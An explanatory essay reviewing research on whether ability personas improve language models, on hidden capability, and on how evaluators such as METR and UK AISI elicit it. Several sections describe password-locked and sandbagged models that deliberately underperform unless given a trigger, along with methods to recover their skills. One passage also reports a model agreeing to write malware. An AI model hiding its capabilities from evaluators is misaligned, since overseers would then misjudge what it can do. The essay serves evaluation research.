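No published study seems to give a sound test of the claims people make about characters like Jane. Such a test would ask the same model the same questions with a series of rising claims, such as an IQ of 100, 130, 160 and 9000, and count the right answers. There also seems to be no sound test of the words "genius" and "superintelligent", or of telling a model that it is a stronger model. Whether extreme praise helps or backfires therefore remains untested.

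The closest experiments used only personas within the ordinary human range. Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, ten times per game, while imagining that it was a certain age. Average winnings rose with the stated age from 2 to 20 but didn't change significantly from 20 to 60. People would expect something similar of real players, so the model may have been following what its training text implies about age. But age isn't a scale of ability as IQ is, so these results may not indicate how a model would respond to being assigned an IQ of 9000 instead of 130.

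*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested weak, average and good student personas, but asked the models to judge how hard exam questions were rather than answer them. The effects were mixed. The weak-student persona raised GPT-4.1's score for identifying hard questions from 0.19 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but several models became worse at identifying easy ones. A real weak student would also find more questions hard, so the persona seems to have changed the model's judgement in the expected direction.

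*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested a professor persona and nine others on questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. The professor persona raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 12.8 points, one of the largest gains in this research. But all ten personas helped this model, and even the least useful added 8.1 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on the persona being a professor. The paper attributes the improvement to personas pushing the model to answer more carefully. Personas lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, and for the most advanced models the choice of persona changed the score by at most 0.8 points.

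A four-day student project in 2025 tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would behave worse if told it was superintelligent. The project didn't measure whether the model became more capable. Across 30 text adventures, Claude behaved slightly more unethically when told this, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It also refused harmful requests more often. In one case, it refused to write malware when told it was superintelligent, but agreed without that description because it reasoned that it wasn't good enough to write malware that worked. Claims about a model's ability may therefore change what it is willing to attempt, which would complicate any test of whether they improve its work.

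### Describing someone less able

A strong player can imitate a beginner but not the other way round, so we would expect an "uneducated" persona to lower scores more reliably than an "expert" persona raises them.

The earlier example of mathematicians and students shows how post-training could create this asymmetry. The base model starts at 45.5%, so a description that leaves only mathematicians adds 49.5 points, and one that leaves only students removes 5.5. The post-trained model starts at 89.5%, so the same descriptions add 5.5 points and remove 49.5. Because post-training has already made the able author the default, praise in the prompt can add little, while a description of a weaker author can remove much more.

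In another experiment by Salewski and colleagues, ChatGPT described car models while playing people of different ages, and an image classifier used only those descriptions to tell 196 kinds of car apart. The classifier was right about 4% of the time with the two-year-old persona's descriptions and 54.9% of the time with the 20-year-old's. The two-year-old's descriptions were too general. For example, it called a Hummer "a big car that goes vroom vroom", which would fit most large cars. No expert persona in any of these studies produced a gain close to 50 points.

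A good vocabulary helps on that task, and a small child's vocabulary is easy to imitate. On questions with an answer key, the pattern is weaker and depends on the model. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the largest Llama and Gemma models ranked the education personas in roughly the expected order on 51% to 88% of the tasks. For the smaller models in those families, and for Qwen at every size, the stated education mostly had no reliable effect.

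Those percentages can't be compared directly with the 37% of tasks on which Llama-3.1-70B improved as an expert. Fidelity compares the education personas with each other, so they could be in perfect order even if the model scored almost the same with the uneducated persona as with none. Irrelevant names and colours also lower scores. To show that the meaning of "uneducated" lowers them, an experimenter would have to compare that persona with an equally long sentence that doesn't mention education.

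A model can also fail to perform as badly as its description implies. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Kumar and colleagues in which models failed to simulate counterfactual personas, whose behaviour differs from the model's own. Post-training rewards right answers, and a model may keep giving them even when its character is supposed to be ignorant. The asymmetry is probably real for tasks where the description changes how much the character says, and for some large models on exams, but it is far from a general law.

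### Why experts add so little

The simplest explanation for why these personas rarely help is that a post-trained model already answers as an able helper. This fits the frequent null results and the Igbo experiment, where only a small model improved much. GPT-3, a base model, also improved a lot with the "masterful French translator" prompt, but this is weaker support because most of the gain probably didn't come from calling the translator masterful.

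None of these studies tested the explanation directly, because they all used post-trained models. A direct test would give the same expert personas to a base model and its post-trained version. If the explanation is right, the base model should improve more.

Redundancy also can't fully explain the results. A redundant sentence should have no effect, but expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.6 points or more. Hu and colleagues also found that models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. If post-training only made personas redundant, those models should have been the least affected. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they have no direct evidence of such a mode.

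Distraction may account for some of the loss, since the long personas lowered MMLU scores more than the minimal ones. *More Than Just Style* (2026) gave models a personality both through the prompt and through further training. The prompts lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about one to six points in all six cases. Training the personality into the weights changed scores by less than 1.2 points in 22 of 24 comparisons. The loss on ARC-Easy therefore seems to come more from the extra text in the prompt than from the personality itself.

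But length alone can't explain why a five-word sentence about a favourite colour sometimes lowers a model's score by many points. Longer personas don't always do more harm, either. They gave the largest gains on MT-Bench and when Hu and colleagues asked models to refuse harmful requests. A long persona describing a safety monitor raised refusals on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the minimal version. A model can readily adopt a manner or policy that the prompt describes, such as refusing dangerous requests, but "be excellent at physics" doesn't describe what to do.

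Graders' preference for style explains much of the rest. Personas gain on structure and apparent expertise when a judge marks the answers, but most of the gain disappears when a program checks them against a key. Both methods can validly give the same answer different scores, because good organisation improves an email but doesn't fix a false step in a proof.

Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the output of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Every persona, even one from an unrelated field, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science. Matching the expert to the question made almost no difference. The researchers think the extra text made the models reason for longer. A persona from the wrong field is a valuable control because, if the experiment had compared only a maths expert with no persona, this gain would have seemed to come from the expertise.

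### How many questions a fair test needs

Most of the average effects in these studies are smaller than about four percentage points, and a test needs many questions to detect a change that small. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on average, and an experimenter tests it on 500. The standard error of its score is about two points, so it could score anywhere from 66% to 74% by chance. If it scored 73% on another 500 questions with a persona, the three extra points could easily be luck.

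Experimenters commonly ask for a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time. If the plain prompt and the persona get different questions, the number needed for each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the usual accuracy and $d$ is the change to detect. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a change of 3 points from 70%, this gives $7.84 \times 0.42 / 0.0009$, or about 3,700 questions for each prompt.

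Using the same questions for both prompts helps a lot, because the easy ones that the model always gets right and the hard ones it always gets wrong no longer add noise. Only the questions whose outcome changes matter. Suppose 10% of outcomes differ, with the persona fixing 6.5% of the answers and spoiling 3.5%. The number needed is then about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.03^2} \approx 870 .$$

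If 20% of outcomes differ, it doubles to about 1,740. A persona that changes many answers in both directions is therefore harder to evaluate than one that changes few, even if the net gain is the same.

Only 11 of the 27 tasks in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues have at least 870 questions, and none has 3,700. The smallest has 200 logic puzzles, and with so few, even a paired test would usually miss an effect of less than about six points. "No significant difference" on such a task doesn't mean that the persona had no effect. Combining all 21,575 questions would make a difference of about 0.6 points detectable in a single model, so a study can find significant average trends even when most of its individual tasks show none.

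Running many small tests also produces false successes. Someone who compares an expert persona with no persona on 27 tasks should expect one or two statistically significant results even if the persona has no effect. A user who tries ten personas on 50 questions and keeps the one that scores highest has mostly selected for luck. That persona needs to be tested on new questions before anyone trusts it.

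A large effect would be much easier to find. In the earlier table with invented numbers, accuracy fell from 71% for an IQ of 130 to 50% for an IQ of 9000. If Jane's accuracy fell that much in a real base model, a student could detect it in an afternoon with about 80 questions for each description.

For a modern assistant, where any effect is probably small, an experimenter could compare a plain prompt with seven others. Six might describe the model as increasingly capable, from "a student" to having an IQ of 9000, and the seventh could be a neutral sentence of similar length. Detecting a change of 3 points would take about 1,400 questions, again assuming that 10% of outcomes differ and allowing for seven comparisons. The eight prompts would then need about 11,200 answers, roughly half the number that Luz de Araujo and colleagues collected from each model for a single persona.

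## Hidden capability and what brings it out

If an expert persona doesn't raise a model's score, the model may have had no better answers to give, or it may have had better answers that the persona failed to bring out. The persona experiments couldn't distinguish these cases, because nobody knew beforehand how well the models could do.

A model's default performance can fall far below what it is capable of. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cites a 2023 finding that subtle changes to prompt formatting moved some open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous skills, reports that elicitation can improve a model about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. That figure includes gains from outside tools and from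 groups of models that criticise each other's work, so better wording probably accounts for only part of it.

### Models with a known hidden skill

To find out which methods recover a hidden skill, researchers need a model they know has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, partly because few natural examples are known. In one natural example they mention, some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

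They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary isn't. An ability description is therefore a reasonable prompt that could reveal a capability the model possesses.

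Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the models did their best work. The password was an ordinary sentence that made no claim about anyone's ability, so it worked only because of this training, like the trigger for the imaginary chess engine hidden in a transformer. The tasks were writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

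The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure each model's score with the password.

| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on one good solution, for tasks with long answers | Often recovered most of the hidden skill |
| Training on a few hundred right answers, for MMLU | Recovered most of the hidden skill |
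| Worked examples in the prompt, for MMLU, with no training | Sometimes not enough |
| Training on many solutions by a weaker model | Better than the weaker model, but often far below the hidden skill |
| Reinforcement learning, with its own attempts marked right or wrong | Recovered most of the skill on the two code tasks, but did worse in maths when its first attempts were too poor |

One solved problem can't teach a model competition maths, so if training on that problem makes the model solve many others, it must have had most of the skill already. MMLU needed more examples, probably because each answer is only one letter out of four, which is at most two bits of information, whereas a written solution shows the model a page of good work. Explaining mistakes in code was a partial exception, because training on reference explanations helped quickly but never raised the score to the level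 the model reached with the password.

The skill also returned on problems unlike those in the demonstrations. Training on 512 examples from one area of maths restored performance in the others, and results on MMLU were similar, though they varied by subject. In another test, the researchers trained a model to do well on maths problems in English and badly on the same kind of problems in Spanish with a different notation. A few good Spanish solutions fixed this. The chess models that played far better in one notation than in another may have had a similar problem, although nobody had deliberately hidden their skill.

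Demonstrations by a weaker model were much less useful. A model trained on solutions from Llama-7B did better than Llama-7B, probably because it couldn't fully imitate the mistakes, but it often stayed far below its own best performance however many solutions it was trained on. So if a model could do better mathematics than anyone alive, training it on human mathematicians' work might mostly teach it to work at their level, much as an accurate predictor writes only what a plausible author would.

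### When nobody can show the model how

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a way to recognise good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version they call expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers and then trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes.

But this depends on the model getting some answers right by luck. If a model solves 5% of the problems, 640 attempts will contain about 32 right answers to learn from. If it solves one in 10,000, there is only a 6% chance that the 640 attempts contain any. The maths results were worse for this reason. The locked model had learned to imitate a weak model, Pythia-1B, which was very bad at competition maths.

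Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a naturally hidden skill might be harder to recover. They trained their models to give good answers when the password was present, which may have made those answers unusually easy to reach without it. In a toy experiment with much smaller networks, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned it afterwards. A naturally hidden skill may also depend on something more complicated in the prompt than a single phrase.

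In a control experiment, training the locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, even though those answers should have taught it nothing useful. Any training may therefore loosen this kind of lock a little, but the effect was far too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses two models that Hofstätter and colleagues built with hidden skills in 2025, and looks for attention heads that can be altered to reveal those skills. It compares this with putting five worked examples in the prompt, writing the beginning of the model's response for it, and fine-tuning (further training on examples). It calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted method and a strong one, since a few correct demonstrations can recover the skill.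 Altering the chosen heads also revealed hidden skills, and had little effect on the models' accuracy when they weren't hiding anything.

None of these experiments is reported to have tested an ability description, such as telling the locked model that it was an expert programmer. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to keep answering badly after many sentences other than the password, including some that urged care or warned of difficult questions. Such a description would probably have failed, but that would only show that the lock worked as intended. The researchers also say that their models are poorly suited to evaluating prompts, because they made no special effort to make the lock resist clever ones.

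The experiments therefore show that a model can have a skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out but training on a single example does. They don't measure how often this happens in models that nobody has locked, or how often a persona would bring out the skill.

### Does reinforcement learning create skill or surface it?

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 became much better at maths and programming after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If this mostly brings out skills that the base model already had, base models must have a great deal of hidden capability. If it creates new skills, they have less hidden capability than the improvement suggests.

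*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the pass@k scores of base models with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing many attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of olympiad-level maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved before this training and at three points during it. The model was trained on one of the two problem sets but not the other.

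| Model | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than quadrupled the single-attempt score on practised problems, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved slightly more than the trained model. The last 300 training steps raised the single-attempt score by 16 points on practised problems but by only three on new ones, and the 256-attempt score on new problems fell by more than four points.

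Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across several families of models and in programming and visual maths. They conclude that RLVR makes a model find its good solutions more often without giving it fundamentally new ways of reasoning. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of those.

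Guessing is unlikely to explain the base model's correct answers to math problems, even with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked by hand its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a guessed program would almost never pass all its tests.

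Their own results include exceptions to the rule. They compared six training algorithms, and one, Reinforce++, finished about half a point above the base model with 256 attempts on both sets of olympiad problems. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six finished slightly above the base model. The largest difference there was 1.2 points, or six problems, which is weak evidence of new skill but still makes "base models always catch up" too strong a claim.

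Yue and colleagues also tested an existing model that had been trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner. After this training, called distillation, the model solved clearly more problems than its base model, even with many attempts. Distillation supplies methods from outside, whereas RLVR works mainly with solutions that the model already produces. Yue and colleagues think RLVR has trouble going further because there are so many possible texts. A language model has far more choices at each step than programs that learned Go from scratch had at each move, so a random search would almost never find a good solution. The model therefore has to start from what the base model tends to write, and it then rarely strays far from that.

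### Replies that report new skill

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds that the model learns to solve a fair number of those that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. As training goes on, the model also loses the ability to solve some problems it could solve before, and these losses increasingly cancel the gains. The total number of problems it can solve can therefore fall even while it learns to solve new ones.

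The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, though. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and the problem will appear to be beyond it. A second set of 256 attempts would then have a 23% chance of solving the problem without any training.

Another experiment in the same work is harder to explain this way. When the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, the trained model's total score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This total includes problems that the base model had solved, so the gain can't come from selecting problems that it had failed by bad luck. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its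 base model's abilities if the problems come in a suitable order.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* explains how training can destroy a skill. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and usually takes a particular wrong approach instead. If training samples eight answers, there is a 92% chance that none is right. The model may then settle on the wrong approach before training has ever rewarded the right one. According to the paper, preventing such losses is a separate task from teaching new skills, and researchers need to do it first if they want to see whether training extends what a model can do.

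*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. A long solution fails if any step fails, so the chance of success falls quickly with length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem in only 0.08% of attempts, and 256 attempts will usually all fail. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time.

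Whether that model has gained a new skill depends partly on how we define one. It could already do every step, but it could hardly ever do them all in a row. The change is enormous if we measure reliability, which a simulated expert needs. We could instead count anything the base model could produce given enough attempts, in which case nothing has been added, but that standard is too generous unless we fix the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even typing random tokens would produce a correct solution.

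*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the view that training surfaces abilities a model already has. It examined the information networks hold internally about errors in their own arithmetic reasoning, and concludes that RLVR improves answers by changing the final output probabilities while leaving that information mostly unchanged. Similarly, retraining only the last layer of the chess network Maia-2 recovered most of the good moves that a low rating had suppressed. The RLVR study covers only arithmetic errors, however, so it can't rule out that training adds other skills.

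The short training runs in these experiments seem mostly to make existing solutions more frequent, though a well-chosen set of problems can add some that the base model would hardly ever find. Yue and colleagues used at most a few thousand problems in their controlled comparisons, and they leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. Their results therefore don't rule out that more reinforcement learning could create a new skill.

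Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved about a tenth of the olympiad problems on a single attempt and two-thirds of them with 256 attempts. It could therefore already produce right answers to many more problems than it usually solved, and 150 steps of training made those answers much more common. An ideal description of a mathematician in a prompt might do the same. No expert persona in the earlier experiments came close to such a gain on questions with an answer key, although those tests used post-trained models.

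The comparison puts prompting at a slight disadvantage, because Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base model no worked examples. They note that the model's replies were often badly formatted or nonsensical. Some of the improvement from training may therefore have come from learning to present an answer properly, just as adding two bare labels greatly improved GPT-3's translations.

### Better answers from an unchanged model

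A user who can reliably check answers can use this hidden capability without retraining the model, by drawing many samples and keeping one that passes.

Without a way to check answers, the user can favour those that the model gives often. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always find the most frequent answer. Suppose a model begins a solution in one of two ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to the right answer, while the second has a probability of 60% and leads to six different wrong answers, each equally often. A program that always takes the most likely first step will get the problem wrong, even though the right answer has a probability of 40% and each wrong answer has only 10%.

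A majority vote over many complete solutions would therefore find the right answer. So would a sampling method that favours more probable complete answers. If it squared the probabilities and rescaled them, the right answer's share would rise from 40% to 73%. These methods need extra computation to compare complete answers, and they fail when the most common answer is wrong.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) examines how to draw out a model's skill without correct answers supplied by people. This would be especially useful for superhuman tasks, where nobody can write demonstrations or grade attempts. But it is hard to know what to reward instead. A developer could reward a model for giving answers that agree with one another, but a model that has picked up a common misconception may apply it consistently. Agreement is better evidence of truth when the model's mistakes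 vary, as the mistakes of weak chess players do.

A model can also spend extra computation on a single long attempt, trying something, noticing that it failed and trying again. This has become important for testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising the number of tokens that agents could use.

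In UK AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task also increased the estimated length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly two hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a low limit made progress between models look slower than it was.

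More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. UK AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A single persona prompt would have to be very good to match the gains from extra tokens.

### What a failure shows, and what a success shows

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. A model that fails ten times out of ten on one fixed prompt could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The model might also do better with a different prompt, a few worked examples or a little training, and the locked models show that the difference can be very large.

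A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which tests the ability to attack industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers and didn't complete the test. UK AISI therefore says the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

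We learn much more from a success than from a failure. If a model solves a new integral after a persona prompt that contains no hint, the prompt can't have supplied the skill, so the success shows only that people had underestimated the model.

Evaluators can still misread a success. The model may have guessed, been given the method in the prompt, or memorised the solution. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, advises evaluators to look for signs of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from existing solutions, or a finished program written without the repeated testing the task should have needed. A memorised solution shows that the model can recall that solution, but is little evidence that it can solve other problems.

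Evaluators can establish that a model has a dangerous skill by eliciting it once, but they can't rule the skill out with any finite list of failed prompts. They therefore have to decide how hard to try before they report that they didn't find it.

### How much effort evaluators ask for

METR warns that an evaluation can easily mislead if nobody deliberately tries to draw out the model's capabilities, and that much stronger capabilities may remain undiscovered even after some effort. Its March 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and to give it the best available software for working on long tasks. The evaluators then improve the setup on practice tasks before measuring the model on separate ones.

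METR asks evaluators to sort the failures that remain. Some are "spurious", meaning that a small fix would remove them on almost any task. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or stopped with plenty of tokens left. Evaluators should correct all of these, even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success. "Real" failures include reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to fix these on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test. A third category covers problems whose fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens.

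Two of METR's examples of spurious failure involve what a model knows about its abilities. In one, the model refuses because it wrongly believes it can't do something, such as use the internet. In the other, it lacks general facts about itself or about what language models are good at, which evaluators can fix by adding the same text to every prompt. An accurate description of the model's abilities might therefore help by getting it to attempt work it would otherwise decline. In the student project on superintelligence, Claude's beliefs about its own ability also affected what it agreed to try. This supports telling a model the truth about its abilities, but not telling it that it has an IQ of 9000.

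METR recommends that evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to do better. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, to see whether evaluators find a skill the model is known to have. METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

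In its July 2025 protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and fix glaring failures. It also asks them to try every prompting technique that could improve performance, including step-by-step reasoning, and to report the ones that didn't work. The techniques it describes in its summary encourage a model to plan or to divide up a task, and don't include telling the model that it is brilliant.

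Since then, computation has become a larger part of the guidance. UK AISI now tests models with several token limits and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", which is enough computation for an evaluator to tell whether the model has stopped solving harder tasks as the limit rises. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, UK AISI treats it as only a lower bound on the model's capability. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in the simulated networks.

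*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends reporting scores across a range of computation and stating exactly how the model could use it. It adds that a score may stop rising because of the test's rules. For example, extra tokens may do little for an agent that can submit only one answer and never sees whether its program ran, but they might help a great deal under other rules. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, also covers elicitation.

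Under METR's guidelines, evaluators have tried enough when they, and preferably a second team, have run out of easy improvements. Neither the guidelines nor UK AISI's summary of its protocol specifies how many prompts are enough. By METR's standard, a developer who gets poor answers from one plain prompt and one expert persona has learned very little about what the model can't do.
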